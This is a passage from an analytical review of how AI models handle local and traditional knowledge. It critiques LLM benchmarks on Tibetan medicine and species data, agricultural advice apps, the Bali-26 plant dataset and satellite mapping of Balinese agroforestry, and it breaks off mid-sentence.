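*TreeProbe* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on Tibetan medicine, comes closer to ethnobotany and tests newer models. The six models date from late 2025 and early 2026 and include GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5. Stronger models were available by the end of 2026. The 4,719 questions cover 467 diseases and come from the *Four Tantras*, the founding text of Tibetan medicine.

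Each multiple-choice question has one right answer and three wrong ones: one from within Tibetan medicine, one from Chinese medicine and one from biomedicine. Chinese-medicine and biomedical doctors supplied the last two by giving their own answers to a neutral description of the case. With no worked example in the prompt, overall scores ranged from 40.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 60.6% for Qwen3.5, and guessing would give 25%. On questions about which medicine to prescribe, these scores ranged from 31% to 66%. With one example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest overall score, 65.9%.

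Zhang and colleagues argue that the errors drift systematically towards other medical traditions. Their measure is

drift = log((C + B + 0.5) / (T + 0.5)),

where C, B and T are the numbers of wrong answers from Chinese medicine, biomedicine and Tibetan medicine. They count anything above 0 as drift, and every model scored at least 0.48. But two of the three wrong options come from outside Tibetan medicine, so a model that picked wrong options at random would score about log 2, or 0.69. Only scores well above that, such as Claude's 0.91, are evidence of drift.

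A follow-up test gives better evidence. The team took treatment questions that a model had answered correctly and asked them again, this time listing the right Tibetan answer with a wrong one from the tradition the model tended to favour. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the wrong Chinese-medicine answer 40.5% of the time and the right Tibetan one 24.0% of the time. The other models that leaned towards Chinese medicine made this mistake less than 12% of the time. Patients may find it harder to notice an answer from the wrong tradition than a nonsensical one, because it resembles real medical advice.

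### Facts about species

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (August 2025), Uryu tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on 21,955 species. The Red List is the main international register of extinction risk. All five models were less than a year old at the time. The table shows how often they were exactly right on average.

| Task | Form of the answer | Exactly right |
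|---|---|---|
| Classify the species, from kingdom to family | Multiple choice | 94.1% |
| Give its Red List category | One category | 27.2% |
| Name the countries where it lives | List of countries | 20.4% |
| Name the threats to it | List drawn from 12 types | 0.2% |

Uryu concludes that models are good at retrieving facts but poor at ecological judgement, and suspects a basic limit in how they work. The results do not clearly separate the two abilities. The models did badly on which countries a species lives in, which is a matter of fact. A species' Red List category is also a published fact, so a model that had memorised it would need no judgement. The models did well only on the one multiple-choice task, and even there accuracy fell from 98.0% to 91.8% when the wrong options were close relatives of the right one. A test of judgement would give a model the population counts and ask it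 to apply the Red List's rules.

On average, the models named the right category 27.2% of the time, less than the 32.2% a program would get by always naming the most common category, though GPT-4.1 reached 42.8%. They were right for 50.8% of mammals but only 19.3% of plants, so people who depend on wild plants have more reason to distrust the models' answers than people who watch mammals.

### Reading accounts of rituals

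Models might not need to remember local practice if they could read accounts of it reliably. *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, January 2026) tested seven models on 567 extracts from anthropologists' accounts of rituals in 73 cultures. For each extract, the models had to report on up to 121 features, such as whether the ritual was a funeral, whether people danced and how aroused they became. The models, most of them released in 2025, included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3.1, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, the web-searching Perplexity Sonar and small versions of Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2.

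The best F1 score on the main set of 115 features was 0.41, which DeepSeek reached when the team took the majority answer from ten runs. The best models scored above 0.60 on the purpose of a ritual and on movements such as dancing, which the texts usually state outright. They scored below 0.30 on features that a reader has to infer, such as psychological discomfort. With longer extracts, they also reported more features that were not in the text.

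For the other six features, such as singing or marching in unison, two people coded each text independently. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.92 for singing but 0.25 for general movement in unison, and the models also tended to do worse where people disagreed. Individual coders missed about half of the features that were present. A single expert coded nearly all of the main set, and if that expert missed features as often, some of the models' apparent false alarms were correct and their score of 0.41 is too low.

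Even so, a community that wanted to make a searchable record from old ethnographies could not rely on these models alone. It might use them to find passages about dancing, but its own readers would need to decide what the dancing meant.

### Adding local documents

Retrieval is one way to improve a model's answers. Software searches a chosen collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. This works only if somebody has written the answer down and the software can find it. Goodall and colleagues gave Perplexity Sonar only the name of each ritual, its culture and the details of the source, and let it search the web. It did no better than the models that had the text, and it did significantly better on European rituals than on those from anywhere else. Web search can therefore repeat the gaps in coverage that retrieval is supposed to fill.

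A collection of local documents avoids some of this. FarmerChat, an advice app from the non-profit Digital Green, began with expert-approved material, including videos of farmers teaching other farmers. By 2024 it had answered more than 300,000 questions in six languages, according to *Farmer.Chat* (2024). But the Rockefeller Foundation, one of the app's funders, reports that relying only on approved material left many questions unanswered. The app now combines several methods. By 2026 it had been downloaded more than a million times and had received over 10 million questions in more than 15 languages, according to Devex's *AI for agriculture*.

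### Training on farmers' own questions

Digital Green also fine-tunes models on questions that farmers have asked. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, who work at Digital Green, describe how they did this for Bihar in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026). Four local experts, including agronomists and people who train farmers, corrected answers to 11,966 questions. The team then broke the answers into short facts, such as a dose of 60 kg of urea per hectare 21 days after transplanting rice, and used most of the questions for training.

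On 1,197 held-out questions, fine-tuning GPT-4o mini raised the share of the experts' facts included in its answers from 26.2% to 50.3%. Expert answers contain about nine facts on average, so the model went from giving two or three of them to four or five. The share of its statements that matched the experts' facts fell from 64.3% to 53.3%, although some of the unmatched statements may have been true. In 308 blind comparisons, agronomists preferred the fine-tuned model's answer 203 times.

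More training data did not always help. When the team added machine-written examples to make a set of about 62,000, the model gave only 23.6% of the experts' facts, fewer than before any fine-tuning. With 130,000 examples, the share rose to 43.8%. Careful answers from a few experts may be more useful than many more doubtful ones, which is encouraging for projects with little money.

Singh and colleagues did not compare fine-tuning with retrieval, and the models they tested are old. Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024, reached an F1 score of 0.48 without fine-tuning, close to the 0.52 of the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini. A stronger model from 2026 might do better than either without fine-tuning, or it might gain as much from fine-tuning as GPT-4o mini did.

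Experts supplied the answers to the farmers' questions, so a farmer's own way of judging when to harvest gets into the training data only if an expert includes it. Harvest timing was the fine-tuned model's weakest topic, with an average F1 of 0.45 compared with 0.61 for irrigation, because the right time depends on the variety, the weather and the market. Devex reports that the app also converts thousands of local crop names into a standard vocabulary, which helps the software match questions but may merge varieties that farmers treat as distinct.

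#### Evidence from users

60 Decibels, a survey company, interviewed users of FarmerChat and compared their answers with the advice in Digital Green's records. The survey covered 450 farmers in Kenya, according to PAEPARD's *AI-powered advisory tool reaching farmers across Kenya* (2026). 60 Decibels reports that 10% of farmers had trouble with the app, mostly for technical reasons, and that some found its answers too long or complex. Because the survey relied on farmers' own accounts, it can suggest whether they acted on the advice, but not whether the advice was right. Farmers trust advice more when it fits their own experience, according to Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*, so they may catch some mistakes but accept others that seem familiar.

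Randomised trials can provide stronger evidence by comparing villages that get the app with villages that do not. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, the registration of a trial in 600 Kenyan villages, lists yields and household income among the outcomes. A second trial covers 317 villages in Ethiopia and runs until the end of 2027, according to *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*. Higher yields would show that the advice is useful, but not that the app contains the knowledge farmers in those villages already had, since new advice from an agronomist could also raise yields.

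### Knowledge that nobody has written down

These benchmarks all need an answer key, which often comes from published sources. A model may have been trained on the same sources, so its score is a poor measure of knowledge that people pass on only by word of mouth. The true gap is probably larger than the tests suggest, because models have had the least chance to learn unwritten knowledge.

Asking local people to write the questions helps, but how much depends on who is asked. Tonja and colleagues hired their writers through Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, and required fluent English and experience of similar work, which few herders or healers would have. Uzor and colleagues had native speakers check every question, and changed or removed any they could not agree on. This makes the answers more reliable, but also excludes customs that differ between villages and remedies that only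 a few families know.

A researcher could instead visit a healer, write down what the healer knows and use it to test a model. If the researcher publishes the questions and answers, later models may be trained on them, and the test will no longer measure unwritten knowledge. Keeping the answers private solves that problem, though the healer must still agree to the test. Some skills, such as judging by eye when a palm is ready to tap, would still be impossible to test this way, because the tapper may not be able to put the judgment into words that can be compared with the model's answer.

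## The Bali plant dataset collected by mobile phone

*Machine Learning in Ethnobotany* (Böhlen and Sujarwo, 2020) describes a training dataset that forest gardeners in central Bali helped to make by filming plants and saying their names, without having to write anything down. The dataset is called Bali-26, after its 26 kinds of plant. Marc Böhlen works on art and computing at the University at Buffalo in New York State, and Wawan Sujarwo is an ethnobotanist. They hoped to counter the loss of plant knowledge on the island and to give that knowledge what they consider its rightful place in machine learning.

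The experiments date from 2020 and 2021, and image recognition has improved so much since then that the scores are mainly of historical interest. But the project is still one of the few in which people who live with the plants did much of the filming.

### Filming in the forest gardens

Böhlen and colleagues first drew up a list of important plants with an expert in Balinese ethnobotany. They discussed each plant with collectors on the island and suggested places to look for it. The collectors then went out separately and filmed the plants with mobile phones. Most of the first collection dates from February and March 2020, when the researchers were in Bali. The local collectors added more videos later, in consultation with the researchers abroad.

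One collector, Made Darmaja, keeps a forest garden in the village of Kerta with dozens of kinds of plants. He also raises catfish, chickens and cattle there, and he keeps pests down while leaving the bees to pollinate his fruit trees. He has no formal training in any of this. Another collector, Gusti Sutarjana, belongs to the family that has held its forest plot for more than seven generations. (One of the project's papers places the plot in Bukian and another in Sekaan.)

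The collectors sent their videos by phone to a server in Switzerland. The researchers checked each delivery and paid for it through a social media app that the collectors already used. Böhlen and Sujarwo fixed the payments in US dollars so that the collectors would gain whenever the rupiah fell. They give an exchange rate of about 16,000 rupiah to the dollar but not the amounts they paid, so readers cannot compare the pay with that of Mechanical Turk workers. They also do not report whether they paid for videos that failed the check.

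The checks caught at least one mistake. On one field trip the team had filmed several species of bamboo for a category meant only for petung bamboo. The researchers asked the local collectors to find more petung, and they filmed several plants and sent the videos. Developers who take pictures from the internet usually can't ask the photographer to take a better one.

### Turning speech into labels

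A phone records sound and video together, so the moment somebody says "mangosteen" marks the frames that show one. Böhlen filed this idea with the university in October 2018, and the project built it into a program called Catch & Release. The program sends the sound to a speech-recognition service, takes still images from the video, and labels them with the spoken name. According to the project's own page, realtechsupport's *Catch & Release*, anyone with a phone and a laptop can use the program to make a dataset.

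Users can also set the labels by hand, and an expert who was not there can add or correct them later. This makes mistakes easier to fix, but it also lets a botanist in an office overrule the gardener about what to call a plant. Böhlen and Sujarwo do not report how many labels came from speech or how often the service transcribed a name incorrectly, so their results test the images but hardly test the spoken labels.

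Catch & Release can also transcribe interviews. It cuts a recording into pieces of 5 to 59 seconds, converts each to text, and drops any text below a confidence level the user chooses. A researcher can then search for a word and jump to where it is spoken in the video. The team tried this on an Indonesian-language interview with Darmaja. They call the accuracy "far from perfect" and recommend using the transcript to navigate the recording, not to replace it.

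They kept costs down by installing a free operating system on used business laptops. They also cut the audio into pieces short enough to stay below the speech service's billing threshold. Training the models required computers with a graphics processor, and a research grant from Google helped pay for it.

The phone recordings contain location data, but Catch & Release has no mapping function. Böhlen and Sujarwo warn that locations can be misused, and they left the function out to prevent this. The protection is partial because their papers name the villages and the gardeners. The project later took up a different kind of mapping, when Böhlen, Liu and colleagues (2021) began to combine the field data with satellite data on land use.

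### Twenty-six plants, twenty-five names

The collectors shot several hundred videos, which yielded more than 50,000 images. Each plant has between 1,200 and 2,500 images, including leaves, flowers, fruit and bark where the collectors could find them. The images of dragon fruit, for example, show old and young leaves, flowers, and fruit at several stages of ripeness, all under one label. Dragon fruit also climbs on many other plants, so the backgrounds vary.

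The dataset has 26 categories, but Böhlen and Sujarwo name only 25 plants. The missing one is almost certainly banana, which appears as a category in the 2021 experiments. One entry pairs "Coffea Arabica" with *Coffea canephora*, the scientific name of robusta coffee, so a user cannot tell which species the images show. Botanists have recorded 1,595 species of seed plants on Bali, and Böhlen and Sujarwo present their 26 categories only as a proof of concept.

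Böhlen and colleagues describe the plants as mainly native to Malesia, the botanical region that includes Indonesia. But at least eight of the 25 named plants, including cacao, papaya and vanilla, originally came from the Americas. Balinese gardeners may still know a great deal about these plants from growing them. The mix of plants weakens the claim that the dataset captures what other datasets lack, because mangoes and papayas grow throughout the tropics and the 1,000-category version of ImageNet already includes banana and jackfruit. Pictures of bark, young leaves and unripe fruit in a working forest garden are probably much rarer.

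### Error rates on Bali-26 and ImageNet

Böhlen and Sujarwo tested five convolutional neural networks, which find small patterns in an image, such as edges, and combine them into larger ones. They trained the networks on half the images and evaluated them on the other half. They used Vanillanet, the simplest network, as a baseline.

| Network | Top-1 error on ImageNet | Top-1 error on Bali-26 | Best training accuracy on Bali-26 |
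|---|---|---|---|
| Vanillanet | – | 57% | 92% |
| AlexNet | 43% | 47% | 97% |
| SqueezeNet | 42% | 62% | 98% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22% | 28% | 99% |
| ResNet-152 | 22% | 21% | 99% |

Böhlen and Sujarwo write that ResNet-152 does just as well on Bali-26 as on ImageNet. This comparison means little, because the ImageNet test has 1,000 categories and Bali-26 has 26. A rough calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose each wrong category has the same small chance e of scoring higher than the right one, independently of the others. With K categories, the network is right with probability

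P = (1 − e)^(K−1).

If P is 78% with 1,000 categories, e is about 0.00025, and the same network would be right 99.4% of the time with 26. Its actual accuracy would be lower, because real mistakes cluster among things that look alike. Even so, an error of 21% on 26 categories is a much weaker result than 22% on 1,000. AlexNet, SqueezeNet and ResNeXt-50 all had higher error rates on Bali-26 than on ImageNet, even though Bali-26 has far fewer categories.

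A recent dataset from Bangladesh suggests that the forest setting makes the Bali plants harder to classify. Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026), in *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, photographed 23 kinds of household and medical waste with phones. ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, reached an F1 score of 98.6% on items it had never seen, although the dataset has only 4,160 images. Most of those images show a single item indoors. In Bali the plants grow into one another, and a single label covers bark, flowers and fruit. Mistaken labels or poor training settings could also have raised the Bali error, and the published results do not separate these causes.

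Mangoes ripen in Bali from November to January and lychees mostly in December, so the collectors saw few of either in February and March. Mango was among the plants on which the networks made the most errors, while they made very few on patchouli and on zodia, an aromatic shrub.

### Frames from the same video

Video frames taken a moment apart are nearly identical. If one is in the training data and the other in the test data, a network can identify the plant correctly by recognising the scene, without having learned much about the plant. Böhlen and Sujarwo write that they shuffled the images before dividing them, and they do not mention keeping all the frames from each video in the same set.

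If they shuffled single frames, nearly every test image had close copies in the training set. For a video that supplies n frames, the chance that a given test frame has no companion in the training half is

(1/2)^(n−1),

or about one in 500 when n is 10. An average Bali video supplied many more frames than that, perhaps 50 to 250.

This kind of overlap can inflate scores greatly. Woo (2026) measured the effect in *The frame-level leakage trap*, using an animated film of 23 scenes and models that separate the colour of a surface from the light falling on it. When Woo divided the film by frame instead of by scene, test scores rose by 1.6 to 2.0 decibels, which means the error was about a third smaller. With longer training, scores rose by more than 10 decibels, and the error was about ten times smaller.

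Jahan and colleagues ran a similar comparison. When photographs of the same item could appear in both the training and test sets, three pre-trained networks scored 100%. On new items they scored about 98% to 99%. A pre-trained network should therefore make almost no mistakes on near-copies of its training images, but ResNet-152 scored 99% in training and 79% in testing on the Bali images. Those figures look more like the result of a test on videos that were new to the network.

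Böhlen and Sujarwo may have kept the training and test videos separate without saying so. Or frames from the same videos may have appeared in both sets, and something else, such as mislabelled images, caused the errors. In that case, the network would probably do worse than 79% on a new mango tree. Either way, the test images came from the same few villages as the training images, and mostly from the same weeks. When Jahan and colleagues tried their pre-trained models on another team's pictures from Dhaka, accuracy fell by 15 to 22 percentage points, and none of the models recognised any mango peels.

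### Markets and building sites

Ethnobotanists want to follow a plant from the forest to where people sell or use it. About 10% of the images of snake fruit, dragon fruit and bamboo show the plants in such places, and Böhlen and Sujarwo tested their best network on 70 to 85 of these images per plant. The network misidentified 38% of the images of snake fruit at a market, 8% of bamboo at a building site and 2% of dragon fruit at a market. With three guesses per image, it missed only 2% of the snake fruit and none of the others, which would be good enough for a person who can pick from a short list.

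Böhlen and Sujarwo attribute these results to a well-trained network's ability to generalise across widely varying contexts. But they report that errors rose markedly when they trained the network without such scenes, so it needed market images in training to recognise fruit at a market. Those training images probably showed the same stalls as the test images. The test images came from "the source videos", and were about as numerous as a random half of the market and building-site frames (60 to 125 per plant). A fairer test would use a market that appears nowhere in the training data.

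The network also cannot identify a picture as a market scene, because no label records the setting. An ethnobotanist could use the network to find pictures of snake fruit in a large collection, but would have to look through them to learn which fruit was for sale.

### More cinnamon, worse lychees

The first field trip produced too few pictures of Indonesian cinnamon, so a local collector found and filmed more trees at various stages of growth. After the researchers added ten twelve-second videos, ResNeXt-50's error on cinnamon fell from 26% to 5%.

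Two minutes of film is very little work for such a gain, and this is the best evidence that the project's method can fix a gap quickly. The size of the gain is uncertain, though, because the researchers may also have added frames from the new videos to the test images, which would have made the test easier as the network improved.

Lychee results got worse after the change, but Böhlen and Sujarwo do not say by how much. Because a classifier divides a fixed total probability among all the categories, training it to predict "cinnamon" more readily can make it misclassify other plants. Cinnamon and lychee trees both have glossy, pointed leaves that are reddish when young, and the collectors had filmed few lychee fruits, which would have distinguished the two. Anyone who adds to one category of such a dataset should therefore retest all the others.

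### Imported models and missing speech data

The project set out to work across gaps in money and technology, but it still relied on foreign resources. Every network except Vanillanet did better when it was pre-trained on ImageNet. Böhlen and Sujarwo call the results without pre-training "lukewarm" but give no figures. They want to stop relying on ImageNet because they consider it biased, and they expect that a much larger Bali collection would make this possible.

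Jahan and colleagues show how much performance a small project might lose by not using ImageNet. They trained the same network, MobileNetV3, with and without ImageNet pre-training, and its F1 score on new items was 97.9% with it and 79.5% without. Pre-training mainly supplies a general ability to pick out edges, textures and shapes, and fine-tuning replaces ImageNet's categories with the new ones. The categories missing from ImageNet therefore do less damage here than they would if people used an ImageNet model unchanged. But a Balinese team that relies on ImageNet is still building on a collection it had no part in making.

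Labelling by speech depended on a commercial Google service. The team had written an open-source alternative but could not use it because they lacked enough Indonesian speech to train it. Two collective projects, NusaCrowd and SEACrowd, have since added to the supply of Indonesian language data, but gaps remain. For *BabyBabelLM* (2025), researchers looked for speech and text suitable for children in many languages. For Indonesian and its local languages, they found only one set of transcribed speech, 4.5 hours long, though they also found books in Balinese.

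Many people in the villages speak Balinese at home. A gardener may know a plant by a Balinese name that an Indonesian speech service would garble or replace with a more common word. The gardener would then have to use the Indonesian name, or somebody would have to type the label.

### Images with more than one plant

In most Bali-26 images, a single plant fills the frame because the collectors photographed one plant at a time with their phones. In the forest, though, bamboo, banana, elephant grass and guava may grow tangled together. In 2021, Böhlen and colleagues tried to measure how complicated such images are and then to recognise the plants in them.

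They compared 1,022 Bali images with 1,000 from ImageNet by their Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of pixels at brightness level i. A blank image has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that uses all 256 levels equally has 8. The team describes the Bali images as almost half a bit higher, although the averages they list differ by 0.36 to 0.40 bits, depending on the colour. The difference was larger, 0.77 bits, when they measured small patches of each image. They also looked for the three patterns that best account for the variation within each collection. These explained 48% of it in ImageNet and only 20% in Bali-26.

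These measures respond to fine detail of any kind, so an English hedge might score as high as a Balinese forest. The team did not compare their images with pictures of vegetation from elsewhere. But the numbers support their complaint that computer scientists call fairly orderly pictures from the internet images "in the wild".

For the recognition tests, the team used object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find and label it. They drew boxes by hand on 94 images of each plant, about 2,400 in all, and fine-tuned four versions of a detector already trained on the standard dataset CoCo. The table compares results on images of one plant with results on forest scenes containing at least two.

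| Detector | Recall, one plant | Recall, forest scenes | F-measure, one plant | F-measure, forest scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

Detector D had the best F-measure on forest scenes, 0.41, and oddly scored lower on single plants. This is probably because wrong extra labels lower the F-measure. If an image shows only a papaya and the detector returns papaya and taro, half its labels are wrong. In a scene with two or more plants, a second label is more likely to be right. Wrong extra labels don't lower recall, which fell for all four detectors in the forest, so they did miss a larger share of the plants there.

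#### The vote among four detectors

Since no detector was reliable alone, the team combined all four. Their program takes several frames from a video, runs every detector on each, counts how often each plant comes up, and keeps those that come up more than once. They tried it on a 19-second video showing cacao and banana. Sugar palm came up six times, cacao four times and banana three times, while taro, bamboo and dragon fruit came up once each.

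The program therefore found both plants but put sugar palm, which was not conspicuous in the video, at the top of its list. The single detectors had found either banana alone or neither plant. By the same F-measure, the vote scores 0.80 on this video and a detector that finds only banana scores 0.67, but one video is not enough to test the method. The team writes on the project's code page, *video informed image classification*, that there is "much room for improvement".

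Voting helps when the detectors make different mistakes. All four had the same basic design and were trained on the same boxed images, so they were likely to share a tendency to mislabel other plants as sugar palm. The program also adds up detections from nearly identical frames, so one detector that repeats a mistake in six frames could produce the whole sugar palm vote by itself.

### What a gardener knows and what the labels record

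Made Darmaja and the other collectors used much more knowledge to make the dataset than its labels contain. For example, they knew where to find cinnamon at different ages. The pictures show cinnamon at these ages, but they all have the same label.

| What a gardener may know | What Bali-26 contains |
|---|---|
| The plant's name | One label per plant |
| How it looks at each stage of growth | Pictures of several stages, with no label for the stage |
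| When it flowers and bears fruit | Pictures mainly from the wet season |
| How to prepare it as food or medicine | Some pictures of plants on sale |
| Its place in rituals or in a family's history | Nothing |

More labels would fill some of these gaps. People in Bali cook young papayas as a vegetable and eat ripe ones as fruit, and a collector could label the two separately because they look different. The team also planned to separate banana as daily food from banana as an offering in the *Panca Yadnya*, the Balinese Hindu rituals. This might work for a picture of a finished offering, but not for one of a banana plant in a garden, which may supply both food and offerings.

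A picture cannot show the importance of a tree that one family has tended for generations. Darmaja could explain that importance in an interview, and Catch & Release could transcribe the interview, but Böhlen and Sujarwo had no way to combine the interviews with the image classifiers. They knew that measurements such as a plant's size could help a classifier, but could not see how to add its ritual importance. Models that accept pictures and text together are now common, so a developer could give a model the transcript along with the image. Recording enough interviews and agreeing with the gardeners on who may use them would be harder.

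### Machine learning in ethnobotany since 2020

Few researchers seem to have followed the Bali project directly. The University at Buffalo's research register lists six citations for *Machine Learning in Ethnobotany* (2020). The closest recent work in Indonesia, *Ethnobotanical risk assessment of visually similar medicinal plants* (Sentana Putra, Syafiq and Syafitri, 2026), uses images for a different purpose, to look for medicinal plants that people could easily confuse. It uses a Siamese network, which measures how alike two images are.

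Limba, Awantara and colleagues (2026) give the best overview of the whole field in *Integrating ethnobotany and quantitative methods*. They searched Scopus, a large index of scientific literature, and found 1,275 papers from 2016 to 2025 that link ethnobotany to quantitative methods. The number published each year rose from 83 in 2016 to 231 in 2025, growing about 12% a year.

The growth rate Limba and colleagues report does not show how quickly ethnobotanists have adopted machine learning, because they do not give a separate number for machine-learning papers. Their search accepted any paper on medicinal plants or traditional knowledge that mentioned words such as "statistic", "quantitative" or "informant consensus", a standard measure of how much people agree about a plant's use. An ordinary village survey with a few percentages could qualify.

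In Limba and colleagues' map of keywords, "machine learning" appears in the same group as "molecular docking" (simulating how a compound binds to a protein) and "network pharmacology" (studying how drugs act on many targets in the body at once). Field surveys and the cultural importance of plants belong to a separate group. Ethnobotanists who use machine learning seem to work mostly on drug discovery, where a model predicts whether a plant's compounds might have a medical effect. Limba and colleagues warn that many of these models are purely theoretical because nobody has checked their predictions in a laboratory.

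India contributed to 242 of the papers, China to 189, Indonesia to 148 and the United States to 146. By this measure, countries of the global south are well represented. Limba and colleagues describe American and European institutions as "methodological hubs" that work with Brazilian and Indonesian universities as "biodiversity data providers". They regard this as a move away from helicopter science, but it resembles the division of labour that Chan and colleagues criticise, in which the north decides what to do with material the south supplies.

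Drug-discovery models also depend on what earlier researchers wrote down. Limba and colleagues caution that models trained on old ethnobotanical texts could further marginalize unrecorded and orally transmitted knowledge.

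## Maps of farms and forests made with local labels

After Bali-26, Marc Böhlen moved from close-up pictures of plants to satellite images of the land they grow on. Governments and aid agencies use maps made from such images to estimate harvests and decide where farmland ends and forest begins. These maps easily miss a Balinese forest garden, because it looks much like forest from above and many of the maps have no category for it.

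### How a pixel gets its category

A satellite measures how much light the ground reflects in several bands, including near-infrared, which people cannot see. The images that Böhlen's team bought from the American company Planet Labs have eight bands and pixels about 3.7 metres across, so each pixel is a list of eight numbers. To train a land-cover model, somebody draws outlines, called polygons, around areas whose cover is known, such as a rice field or a clove plantation. A program samples pixels from inside the polygons and learns which numbers go with which category. It then assigns one of these categories to every other pixel in the image.

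A support vector machine does this by drawing a boundary between two categories at a time. In its simplest form it computes

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + b,

where x₁ to x₈ are the pixel's eight numbers, and picks one category if s is positive and the other if s is negative. Training sets the w's and b so that the boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. With 20 categories there are 190 pairs to compare, and the category that wins most often gets the pixel. A random forest instead takes a vote among many decision trees, each of which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers. A U-Net is a neural network that looks at a block of neighbouring pixels together, so it can also use texture, such as the even rows of a plantation.

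None of these programs can map what the images do not show. Coffee in Bali often grows under clove trees, and *Who speaks for the forest?* (2022), a FOSS4G conference talk by the Bali team, explains that telling the two crops apart requires field visits, even with images that have three-metre pixels.

### Categories made for other landscapes

The European Union's land-cover inventory, CORINE, has 44 categories. Sughiarta, Kurnianingsih and colleagues point out in *GeoAI in resource-constrained environments* (2024) that it concentrates on European landscapes and does not cover tropical rainforest or desert in detail. CORINE includes agroforestry, but defines it as crops or pasture under forest trees, as in the oak pastures of Spain and Portugal. Its standard maps also leave out any area smaller than 25 hectares.

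Both rules fit Bali badly. *Agroforestry in the Alas Mertajati of Bali, Indonesia* (Liu, Iryadi and Böhlen, 2023) describes plots that range from a fraction of a hectare to five hectares or somewhat more, and that may combine banana, coffee, avocado, jackfruit, clove and taro. A mapper who followed CORINE's rules would probably merge such a plot with the forest around it. The Balinese also use different words for land depending on who lives where, which pixels don't show. A field some way from the houses is an *abian*, a garden near the house is a *kebon*, and the green space right beside the house is a *telajakan*.

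European categories are only part of the problem, since Indonesia's own mapping agency does not recognise agroforestry as an official land-cover category either.

### Eleven maps of African cropland

"Cropland" means different things on different maps. *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (Kerner, Nakalembe and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 public maps in eight countries. The European Space Agency's WorldCover map classifies woody crops as trees or shrubs. GLAD, another global map, excludes woody crops and shifting cultivation from cropland. A third map, GFSAD, includes orchards, coffee and tea. Of the three, only GFSAD would therefore show a coffee farm as cropland, even if all three were perfectly accurate by their own definitions.

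In every country, all 11 maps agreed on cropland in fewer than 0.5% of pixels. Unanimity among 11 maps is a very strict test, so this result is less bad than it sounds. If each map found 65% of the cropland and the maps' errors were independent, all 11 would agree on less than 1% of it (0.65¹¹ ≈ 0.009).

The F1 scores are more informative. Kerner and colleagues checked the maps against 3,386 sample points, which at least two people had labelled without seeing the maps.

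| Country | Average F1 of the 11 maps | Best single map | Land on which the maps split 5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | 0.21 | Digital Earth Africa, 0.46 | 2.9% |
| Uganda | 0.44 | GLAD, 0.57 | 11.6% |
| Kenya | 0.56 | GLAD, 0.75 | 5.0% |
| Rwanda | 0.71 | Digital Earth Africa, 0.85 | 24.0% |

The maps perform worst in Mali, but they also agree most there, because most of the country is clearly not farmland. Only about 2% of the Malian sample points were crops, so a map from the software company Esri classified 97% of the points correctly even though it marked none as cropland.

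Maps built from separate regional models tended to beat those from a single global model. Kerner and colleagues note that this may also be because two of the three global maps used single images instead of following the land through the seasons. The third global map, WorldCover, was among the best overall. The real scores may be somewhat lower than the published ones, because the researchers kept only the points on which all the labellers agreed. This made the labels reliable but probably removed many of the mixed plots that are hardest to classify.

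### The Alas Mertajati

The Alas Mertajati is a highland forest in central Bali and a source of fresh water for the island. The Tamblingan, an Indigenous community with ties to the area since at least the tenth century, claim it as ancestral land. The Indonesian government has designated it a state forest. The Tamblingan and the government both say they want to protect it sustainably, but they disagree about what that involves.

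The Wisnu foundation, a Balinese organisation that has mapped 28 traditional villages by hand, works with the Tamblingan and oversaw the satellite project. Sughiarta and colleagues, who include Wisnu staff, hope a map of agroforestry will give the community evidence of sustainable farming to show the authorities. The map could also hurt the community's case, because an official might treat a farmed plot inside a state forest as an encroachment. The published results cover the maps' accuracy but not whether the maps have affected the dispute.

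#### Plots that experts classify differently

The team first marked likely areas on satellite images. Where they were unsure, they asked residents to film the place and upload the video, or to send coordinates and a land-cover category written on paper. In January 2023, they collected almost 100 samples in the field with a local expert.

Several plots first thought to be agroforestry turned out to be mixed forest or mixed garden. Members of Wisnu and the research team later moved some plots to another category. Mixed gardens tend to be tidier and closer to larger roads, but many of the same plants grow in both. If people who know the area disagree about a plot, no model can match all of their labels, and a high score partly measures how well the model has learned one group's decisions.

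Liu and colleagues settled on about 15 to 20 polygons for most categories. Adding more did not always help, and improving one category could make another worse. Similarly, extra cinnamon videos had worsened the lychee results in Bali-26.

#### The scores

The table shows F1 scores for agroforestry and some of the categories that look most like it in satellite images.

| Category | Random forest | Support vector machine | U-Net |
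|---|---|---|---|
| Agroforestry | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Mixed forest | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Clove plantation | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Mixed garden, first type | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Rice paddy, second type | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.98 |

Sughiarta and colleagues report the best results from all their test runs, which somewhat inflates the scores. As with the video frames in Bali-26, pixels from the same plot may also be in both the training and test data, which would inflate the scores further.

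The U-Net scored higher, but the team thinks it overestimates how much agroforestry there is. The model takes in blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, which cover roughly a quarter to a third of a hectare, and some of the plots are smaller than that. It labels each pixel separately, but based partly on the pixels around it, so it could extend a small plot into the forest next to it.

A high F1 score and an exaggerated area can easily go together, because the score covers only land that somebody has labelled. Suppose agroforestry really covers a share a of the area, and the model finds a share r of it but also mislabels a share f of all other land. The map will then show

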